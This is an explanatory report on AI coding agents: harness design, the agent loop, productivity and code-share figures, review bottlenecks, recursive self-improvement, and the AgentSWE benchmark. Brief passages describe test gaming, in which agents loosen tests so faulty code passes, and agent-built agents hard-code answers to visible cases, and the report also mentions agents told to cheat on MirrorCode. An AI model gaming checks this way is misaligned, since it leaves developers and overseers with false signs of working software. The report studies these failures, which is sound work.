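# AI Agents That Write Software and Build Other AI Systems: Economic and Safety Implications

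## What is a coding agent, and what can it build?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code to complete a software task. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, changes them and runs the result, repeating these steps until the program works or the agent stops. Well-known examples are Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code. Programmers use these agents for everyday work such as fixing bugs and adding features. AI companies also use them to build other agents and help develop new AI models, which is why coding agents now figure in debates about economic power, the pace of AI research and human control over AI.

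### The model and the harness

A coding agent combines a model with a harness. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out two properties of models that affect everything built on them. The model draws its tokens at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while people use it, so it keeps no memory from one conversation to the next.

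A model alone can only produce text. The harness is the ordinary code around it that turns some of this text into action. It gives the model tools, such as commands for opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back. It can also make up for the model's lack of memory between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves notes in a file as it works and loads the beginning of that file into each new session. Many harnesses also contain safety checks. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* rejects any attempt to reach files outside the project folder and inserts a reminder when the agent keeps repeating the same action.

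How much the harness contributes depends on the conditions. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a large effect when the model had very little room for text, only 20,480 tokens at a time. The study ran one model under two settings of the same harness. One setting kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results and reacted when the work stalled, which raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses as their makers ship them, and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how far scores move by chance. No harness led consistently, and changing the model mattered far more. On the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model solved 10 to 15 and the strongest solved 36 to 38, depending on the harness.

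Other studies report bigger harness effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark in which changing the harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as changing the model. But Liu and Han note that one harness in that benchmark scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread reflects how well the testers had connected each harness to the test.

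An agent's behavior depends on its harness as well as its model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that developers update harnesses much faster than they retrain models, and that an update can change which tools the agent has or when it stops. An agent may therefore behave differently from one week to the next even if its model hasn't changed.

### One bug fix, step by step

A coding agent works in a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools, the user's request, and a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. The model returns either a request to use a tool or a final message, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt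 back to the model. The loop may take hundreds of rounds to finish.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built one of the early coding agents. An example from their paper, *SWE-agent*, shows what happens inside the loop. It involves a real rounding bug in marshmallow, a Python library for converting data between formats.

1. **Read the repository.** The repository is the folder that holds a project's code and its history. SWE-agent searches it with commands that return at most 50 matches, and opens files through a viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, because irrelevant text costs money and can distract the model.
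2. **Form a plan.** The model writes down what it will try. SWE-agent requires a short written thought before every action. Codex goes further and has a separate tool for keeping a task list.
3. **Edit.** The agent changed the faulty file so that it used Python's rounding function. SWE-agent checks each edit for basic errors such as broken syntax. It discards a bad edit and shows the model what was wrong.
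4. **Run the test and read the result.** A short script that reproduced the bug had printed 344. After the edit, the agent ran the script again and it printed 345.
5. **Try again, if necessary.** Had the script still printed 344, or crashed, that output would have gone into the next prompt and the model would have produced another attempt. Here the agent took the new number as a sign of success and deleted the script.
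6. **Submit.** The harness gathered the edits into a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed. This is the standard form of a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

The order of steps in the loop can vary. Claude Code may run the tests before looking for the relevant files when asked to fix failing tests. Commercial agents also fit the loop into an ordinary office routine. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a person assigning a reported problem to the agent much as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a separate copy of the code in a temporary environment, opens one pull request per task, and must finish within 59 minutes.

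The loop has two weak points. First, a test covers only the behavior that somebody thought to check. When Yang and colleagues sorted SWE-agent's failures, about half were fixes that did not solve the problem or solved only the exact case in the bug report. The model was from 2023, and today's models fail much less often, but an incomplete fix can still pass a narrow test. Second, every round makes the prompt longer, and a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). Harnesses therefore replace older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this can lose instructions from early in the conversation. If a user says "never touch the billing code" at the start, that instruction may be missing from the prompt three hours later unless it is in a file that the harness reloads.

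### Subagents and orchestration

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and directs. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the usual reason to use one is that a side task, such as searching a large codebase, would fill the main conversation with text that nobody needs again. The subagent does the search in its own context window and returns only a summary. This saves space in the main agent's context, but the main agent doesn't see the work behind the summary. A subagent can have its own instructions, tools and permissions, and can run on a cheaper model. It can also start other subagents, down to a fixed depth.

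Orchestration means dividing work among several agents and combining their results. It is hard for reasons familiar from human organizations. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes programming tools. The team began with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file, locking the file so that no two agents took the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The team then tried a hierarchy, which worked. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, worker agents completed them without regard to the wider project, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. An extra role for quality control created more bottlenecks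 than it solved, so the team dropped it.

### Software, agents and models

Coding agents can build three quite different things, and evidence about one says little about the others.

**Ordinary software** is any program that does its job without an AI model inside. In an extreme case, Lin reports, Cursor's hierarchy of agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines of code from scratch in close to a week. But Fortune (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete, expensive to run and not ready for production.

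A coding agent can build **another agent** by writing a new harness around an existing model. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as $a = (h, m)$, where $h$ is the harness and $m$ the model, and calls the coding agent the builder. In one task, the builder must produce an agent that translates scientific papers in PDF form. The builder receives a written requirement and two sample cases, and writes the code that plans the work, calls the model and checks the output, without changing the model itself. The finished agent runs by itself whenever a customer needs a translation, unlike a subagent, which serves the agent that started it. Most of the agents built in *AgentSWE* worked badly.

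**A new model** requires training code, data and training runs, which produce a new set of parameters. Agents do parts of this work, but no agent yet does all of it alone for a leading model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test, repeated with each release, in which the company's model, Claude, must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company cautions against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

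The difference between changing a harness and changing a model's parameters matters for safety as well as engineering. A person can read a harness and undo a change to it, whereas a change to a model's parameters can affect every later decision and is harder to trace to its cause or to reverse.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and developing their own more capable successors. In the full version Anthropic describes, they do so without human help. In mid-2026, the company wrote, "We are not there yet." People can easily apply the term too broadly, since almost any use of AI in an AI company helps to improve AI somehow.

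A survey of the field offers a useful dividing line. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, separate changes to the code an agent works on from lasting changes to the agent itself. They describe the agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ stands for its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), $H_t$ for its architecture (the harness, the workflow and any team of agents), and $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters. Fixing the rounding error in marshmallow changed none of the three. Suppose, however, that the agent had also saved a note about rounding errors and used it on later bugs. That would change $S_t$. Rewriting its own harness would change $H_t$, and training the model on records of past repairs would change $\theta_t$.

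The survey counts a change as self-evolution only if it meets four requirements. The change must alter part of the agent, come from the agent's own coding experience, and be used in later work, and the agent must then do better than the old version under comparable conditions. Saving a note is not enough by itself. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a lesson drawn from one bug may be wrong for the next.

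By this standard, the 52-fold speedup was not self-improvement, because Claude wrote better code for training a separate small model and did not itself change. Claude is also not improving itself when it writes most of the code for Anthropic's engineers, although this may well help them finish the next Claude sooner. People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, so each round of improvement can't proceed without their decisions.

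An agent that rewrites its own notes or harness meets the survey's threshold, but full recursive self-improvement would also require it to develop the next model. Most research so far stops short of that, and only 14 of the 108 methods in the survey mainly update the model's parameters. Full recursive self-improvement is important because the system produced in one round would do the work of the next, so gains could build on each other.

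### From code completion to delegated work

Zhou and colleagues begin their account of the technology with research from 2021 on models that generate code. The first tools mostly finished the line a programmer was typing, as a phone suggests the next word. Chatbots followed, and from 2023 programmers at Anthropic and elsewhere copied short pieces of code from a chat window into their files.

The working loop let models solve more software problems. In 2024 SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects. The best earlier system, which wrote its fix in one go without running anything, had solved 3.8%.

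Commercial agents arrived the next year. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* dates the release of Claude Code to February 2025 and the releases of OpenAI's Codex agent and GitHub's Copilot agent to May. In its announcement, GitHub told users to "just assign a task or issue to Copilot" and wait for a pull request, as the programmer's job began to shift from writing code to reviewing it.

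By 2026, coding agents could complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. According to METR measurements cited by Anthropic, this time rose from roughly four minutes for Anthropic's best model in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Agents at Anthropic now hand hours of work to other agents.

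## How much ordinary software do coding agents write, and how good is it?

At some technology companies, AI now writes most of the new code. Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's share passed 90% in September 2026. Across public projects on GitHub, only about one in six pull requests shows visible signs of a coding agent. The companies reported their own figures and counted different things.

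### What the percentages count

Google's figure covers new code that AI generated and developers then reviewed. It doesn't separate code written by agents from single lines that a programmer accepted while typing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that Microsoft's chief executive gave a share of 20–30% in April 2025, but only for some projects. Others count pull requests instead of lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that labels pull requests created by AI. The labeled share rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. Pull requests vary greatly in size, so this share may differ from the share of code that AI wrote.

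Anthropic's figures have caused the most argument. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told the businessman Marc Benioff that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Journalists reported that answer, but Amodei had qualified it when Benioff asked again, saying it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly.

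The AI safety research organization Redwood Research disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run only once.

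Both numbers can be right. Suppose a company's people and agents each write 500 lines of merged code in a day, and the agents also write 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. The agents would have written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

Redwood asked Anthropic to publish a clearly defined figure for how much of its code Claude writes, and the company later did. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this a conservative count because its tracing system misses some of Claude's lines, and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining code. The company's leaders were still quoting 90% or more in public, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

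The latest figure, from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's "code contributions" in September 2026 (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). A contribution may not be the same unit as a merged line, so part of the rise from 80% to 90% could reflect a change in what the company counted. The old dispute over definitions mattered less by then, because the share was high on either one.

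A high share of AI-written code doesn't measure how much more useful software a company produces. In the same filing, Anthropic reported that code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. It had reported an eightfold increase for the previous quarter and called even that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Redwood guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because agents make it easy to produce code of little value. A reader objected that merged code must still meet the company's standards and would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold, but neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

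### Public pull requests by agent

Outsiders can count coding agents' contributions to public GitHub projects because many agents sign their work. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November 2026. Of these, 17.8% carried an agent's mark, nearly always Claude Code's. The weekly totals for the main agents were as follows.

| Agent | Public pull requests, latest full week in November 2026 | Type of count |
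|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1.9 million | Estimate |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 286,000 | Estimate, cloud version only |
| Cursor | 107,000 | Background agents only |
| Devin (Cognition) | 14,774 | Exact |
| Copilot agent (GitHub) | 170 | Exact |
| Jules (Google) | 9 | Estimate |

These totals are a poor guide to market share. An agent that works inside a programmer's editor usually leaves no mark, because the code goes out under the programmer's name. The totals also leave out companies' private projects, and GitHub sells Copilot mainly to companies. The counts for Copilot and Jules, in the bottom two rows, look especially doubtful. Both fell by about 99% or more within four weeks, and it seems more likely that the signals Amplifying relies on changed than that almost everyone stopped using both products. Amplifying's figure of 1.9 million Claude Code pull requests in a single week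 is also hard to reconcile with the all-time total of 4.2 million it gives elsewhere.

The sampled share is more trustworthy, but it also depends on which pull requests are in the denominator. Amplifying found a mark on 30.1% of public pull requests in October when it looked only at 32 programming languages and related tools. The share ranged from 16.3% for Vue, a tool for building web pages, to 42.6% for Apple's language Swift. These figures exclude unmarked work, so the true shares are higher.

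### Testing, migration and maintenance

Programmers spend much of their time keeping old software running, and agents now do a good deal of this maintenance. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Work like this suits an agent because the faults are scattered through unfamiliar code, which people are slow to learn, and the error rate shows whether the fixes work.

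However, Anthropic gives the case as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. If nobody would have paid an engineer to spend four years on these errors, the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's wages.

Agents also help with migration, moving a program to a different language, library or system. The Decoder reports that agents and developers working together at Google finished a complex migration six times faster than a year earlier. In a migration, an agent can check its work by comparing what the new program does with what the old one did.

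When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

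Agents also write tests. In Amplifying's sample of merged pull requests, 69.2% of those from Codex and 47.5% of those from Claude Code changed at least one test file. These figures don't measure the quality of the tests, since an agent can write a test that checks very little or loosen an existing one until faulty code passes.

### Rebuilding whole programs

The research group Epoch AI built the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR to measure how large a piece of software an agent can produce alone. The agent must recreate an existing program from scratch without seeing its code. The 25 programs include file utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs.

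The agent can run the original program any number of times and has its documentation and some sample tests, but no internet access. It must design and write the whole new program, often in a different programming language. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent never sees 34% of them, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. The testers also copy the finished code to a separate environment without the original program, so the new program can't call it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

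MirrorCode lets agents spend far more than most coding tests do, which often stop at $1 to $10 per task. In one run, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and used $2,600 of computing. In a better-known run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they narrowly failed under the benchmark's rule.

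Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Newer models have appeared since. Memorization may have raised the scores, because the original programs are open source and some of their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Epoch AI therefore doubts that memorization explains most of the results, but can't rule out some effect.

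MirrorCode tests whether an agent can build something large when the goal is completely clear, because the agent has a finished product to imitate. Most companies can't give their programmers that. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary office work. The company licensed private code from businesses and set agents ten tasks involving problems such as correct billing, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%, whereas the leading models now score close to the maximum on SWE-bench, which uses public code.

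Ten tasks are too few for a precise ranking, but there are good reasons to expect lower scores on private code. The models can't have seen it in training, and an agent has to discover rules that exist only in that company, such as how it treats a customer who changes plans mid-month.

### Do developers work faster?

In early randomized trials, developers using AI coding tools finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster, according to He and colleagues. The largest trial included 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain in that trial at 26%, most of it among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

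METR tested that group in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed it had made them faster. This is a serious problem for the field because many productivity studies simply ask people how productive they feel.

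That result is out of date, since it came from 16 developers, experts in their own projects, who used tools that are now several generations old. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain, and the plausible range for the returning group ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

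METR (2026) considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and probably understated the gain. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it unclear how long each task took.

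METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. The people who rely most on agents are the hardest to study, because researchers have to ask them to stop using agents for the experiment.

Researchers can instead look at what developers produce in their normal jobs. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who started using Claude Code or GitHub's similar tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The gain lasted all four months, so it was not just due to novelty. Because these engineers already had Copilot in their editors, the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools.

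He and colleagues found a larger gain over a longer period. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of their mid-sized company told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Simply comparing AI users with everyone else would have misled them, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they adopted AI. They compared each developer with that same person's earlier record instead. Their basic model is

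$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything about a developer that stays the same, such as skill. $\text{Adopted}_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_1$ measures the change that comes with AI use. $\text{Post}_t$ marks the months after the order to double output, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation that the model leaves unexplained.

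The order itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target of doubling output. With strict controls for month-to-month changes across the company, AI use accounts for a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase may have had other causes.

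Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise their count, since the pull requests grew larger and more of them contained new features or bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, and because the gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

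More output doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a press estimate that one heavy user at Meta may have run up more than $1.4 million in AI costs in 30 days.

### Defects, security and maintainability

He and colleagues found that the company's rates of undone changes and of fixes after merging both stayed flat. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious bugs from agents, but weaker evidence about hidden bugs, because a team can only undo a mistake that somebody has noticed.

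Studies disagree about how maintainable AI-generated code is, meaning how easily people can understand and change it later. One study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality. Others found that AI-generated code adds technical debt, the shortcuts that make later changes harder, and that developers must rewrite agents' code more often. But in one controlled experiment, developers who later extended code written with AI's help had no extra difficulty. Both findings could be true, because technical debt builds up over many changes and a single follow-up task may be too short to reveal it.

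The models are also changing faster than researchers can publish. Anthropic says Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Its staff don't all agree, and the company is judging its own product. But it also reports that employees have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often over the past year, which is consistent with the claim.

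Security is harder to judge from these measures. A program with a security flaw may work perfectly for years until an attacker finds the flaw. Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should, so they can miss things it must never do, such as showing one customer another's records. Flat rates of undone changes are therefore almost no evidence of whether agents write secure code.

Code written by people has serious flaws too. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used software, much of which presumably predates coding agents. A fair study would have to compare code that agents and people wrote for similar tasks, and search both equally hard for flaws.

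### Why human review becomes the slowest step

Agents have made writing code much faster, but the colleague who reviews a pull request still reads at about the same speed. A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of total time that goes into the step that gets faster, $s$ is how many times faster it gets, and $S$ is the speedup of the whole process. If writing code takes half the time in a project and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if agents wrote code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain.

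In practice it can be worse than this, because the other half grows when there is more code to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved code without writing a comment. This pattern is what one would expect from tired reviewers, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. The company measured merged pull requests, which reflected the faster output but not this change in reviewing.

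Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there too, now that so much more code is moving through the company.

On public GitHub, people often merge coding agents' pull requests without a second person reviewing them. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, excluding small personal projects, and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Nearly all of the Copilot agent's pull requests had been reviewed this way, but most of those from Codex and Devin had not. Half of Devin's unreviewed pull requests were merged within 20 minutes, compared with almost two hours for the reviewed ones.

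Merge rates are a bad measure of quality. About 91% of Claude Code's recent public pull requests were merged, but people who are the only reviewers of changes they asked an agent to make will approve most of them.

Programmers review code to find bugs and to learn what their colleagues have changed. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who ever reads it closely. If nobody does, the team owns software that none of its members understands.

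### What automated review catches

AI can also review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company tested the reviewer on past changes. It would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, before they reached users.

That is a useful result, because these bugs had got past good engineers and caused trouble. But the reviewer would still have missed two-thirds of them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms it raised. This matters because a tool that flags every second change would catch many bugs, but engineers would soon ignore it.

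Anthropic describes the code in this test as the work of its engineers, so the result mainly shows that Claude can find mistakes made by people. Claude may do worse on code it wrote itself, since a model that misunderstood a task while writing could misunderstand it again while reviewing. A model from another company might avoid some of these mistakes, although different models can miss the same errors.

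Automated review has become routine all the same. At the company in He and colleagues' study, bots wrote about half of all review comments.

### The load on GitHub and on maintainers

The growing volume of code also strains the services that programmers share. GitHub received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Its chief operating officer said the company was "pushing incredibly hard" to add capacity.

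Open-source projects have a harder problem than GitHub, which can buy more computers. Many depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, to decide which changes to accept. Someone with an agent can now produce a plausible pull request in minutes and send it to a project they barely know. The maintainer still has to work out whether the change is correct and whether it belongs in the project. A company can hire reviewers or tell its staff to submit less, but a volunteer can mostly just work longer, ignore submissions or refuse contributions from strangers.

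It's hard to say how heavy this load has become, because many agent pull requests go to the author's own projects and make no work for anyone else, and Amplifying's totals don't separate these from the rest. However, research that He and colleagues cite suggests that the extra output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Even correct security reports add to maintainers' work. Anthropic says that since Mythos Preview began finding thousands of flaws, repairing them has been the slow part of defending software. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write or check a fix, and release a new version without breaking the programs that depend on the old one. Agents can help with all of this, but maintainers then have to review the agents' fixes.

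## Can coding agents build other agents that work?

Coding agents can build agents that run, but most of these agents don't do the job the customer described. The most detailed evidence comes from the AgentSWE benchmark of October 2026, in which the best builder averaged 19.1 out of 100 when creating an agent from scratch. Newer models do better at the narrower job of writing a harness for coding tasks, and the best has roughly matched Claude Code there.

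### How AgentSWE works

Wang and colleagues set up each of AgentSWE's 25 tasks like a customer's order. In ten creation tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder and must produce a whole agent, such as one that operates a desktop computer or proves theorems. In ten editing tasks, it must add a feature to an existing agent product, such as Aider or OpenHands, without breaking what already works. In five optimization tasks, it receives a working agent and tries to raise that agent's score on an established test.

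For each creation or editing task, the builder sees a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit a version of its agent, get a score and comments on the two examples, and try again. Creation tasks allow up to ten submissions in eight hours. The testers then freeze the agent and run it on six cases the builder never saw. Optimization tasks have 10 to 50 visible cases and 25 to 100 unseen ones.

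The held-out cases test behavior that the requirement specifies but the examples don't show. In the PDF translation task, one visible case is a four-page English document, with one scanned page, to translate into Chinese. One held-out case is a two-column paper to translate into Japanese, with a paragraph that continues on the next page. Under the requirement, each request names its own languages and the agent must work out the reading order of every page, so a careful builder can prepare for other languages and layouts.

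All agents built for the same type of task call the same model, so that differences in their scores come from what the builders wrote. For creation and editing tasks, an AI judge grades each result against a detailed scoring guide. In PDF translation, 70 of the 100 points are for an accurate translation with formulas and data intact. An agent that fails to start, runs out of time or produces no readable file gets zero.

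### Fidelity and gap closure

Wang and colleagues call the quantity they want to measure fidelity, meaning how well the delivered agent serves the requirement on cases the customer hasn't shown the builder:

$$F(\hat{a};q) = V(\hat{a}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat{a}(x)}\,[\mu_q(x,y)]$$

Here $q$ is the requirement, $\hat{a}$ is the delivered agent, and $\mathcal{X}_q$ is the set of all cases that the requirement covers. For a case $x$, the agent produces a result $y$, and $\mu_q(x,y)$ grades from 0 to 1 how well that result meets the requirement. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over cases and over repeated runs of the same case, because an agent may fail on a case that it solved earlier. $V$ is 1 if the agent meets basic conditions, such as starting properly, and 0 if it doesn't, so even a well-designed agent has a fidelity of zero if it never starts.

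The benchmark estimates fidelity from held-out cases because nobody can run every possible case. The testers chose those cases to cover many different parts of the requirement, but a real customer might mostly send easy requests. An agent with a low score could therefore still be somewhat useful in everyday work.

For optimization, the measure is the share of the remaining gap that the builder closes:

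$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{start}}}{100 - J_{\text{start}}}$$

$J_{\text{start}}$ is the starter's score on the established test, $J_{\text{new}}$ is the delivered agent's score, and 100 is the ceiling. If the starter scores 40 and the delivered agent scores 42, the builder has gained 2 of a possible 60 points, which closes 3.3% of the gap to 100. If the starter had scored 90, the same two points would close 20% of the gap. The result is negative when the builder makes the agent worse. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered one agent's score from 50 to 25, a result of −50%.

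### What the builders achieved

The main comparison covered five models, all running in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Builder's model | Creation (0–100) | Editing (0–100) | Optimization (gap closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

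Of the 50 creation runs, 20 scored zero and only three scored above 50. All three were for proving theorems or repairing bugs. Qwen3.6 scored zero on editing because it never submitted anything, usually ending its session right after announcing a plan.

The optimization results are noisy. Repeated scores of the unchanged starter for PinchBench, a test of office tasks, had a standard deviation of 20.8 points. Only five of the 25 optimization runs differed from their starters by more than chance would explain, three for the better and two for the worse. Still, builders can clearly repair some faults that show up in the feedback. In one of the successes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first version of a web research agent scored zero on every visible case. The builder worked out that it had dropped a login header that the starter sent with every request. It restored the header and improved the agent's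 research instructions, and the agent's held-out score was 46, compared with the starter's 18.

Wang and colleagues didn't test any Claude model or OpenAI's GPT-6 series as a builder. In a smaller study, they tested the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which averaged 33.5 on three creation tasks, compared with 23.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's score is higher, but still far from that of an agent a customer could rely on.

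### Three ways that agent-built agents fail

**Some agents overfit to the visible cases.** Eleven creation runs produced agents that scored at least 90 points on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. A customer who saw only the visible cases would probably have accepted all eleven agents.

The database analysis agent that Qwen3.6 built is an extreme example. It was a 2,073-line script that never called the model. The script searched for phrases from the two example requests and ran database queries written for exactly those requests. Its score on the examples climbed from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. On five of the six held-out cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". On the sixth, it looked for a table that didn't exist.

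**Code can look complete but do nothing useful.** One builder gave the AI assistant OpenClaw a feature for handing over work between channels. On one held-out case, the new code made 53 calls and OpenClaw rejected all of them, but the run still passed the benchmark's basic checks. In 28 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything, some new features were missing, unused or only partly implemented.

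Reading the code is a poor way to find this problem. An AI judge reviewed the source code of every agent from the creation tasks without running it. With Qwen3.6 excluded, the judge gave an average code score of 44.2 to the agents that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others.

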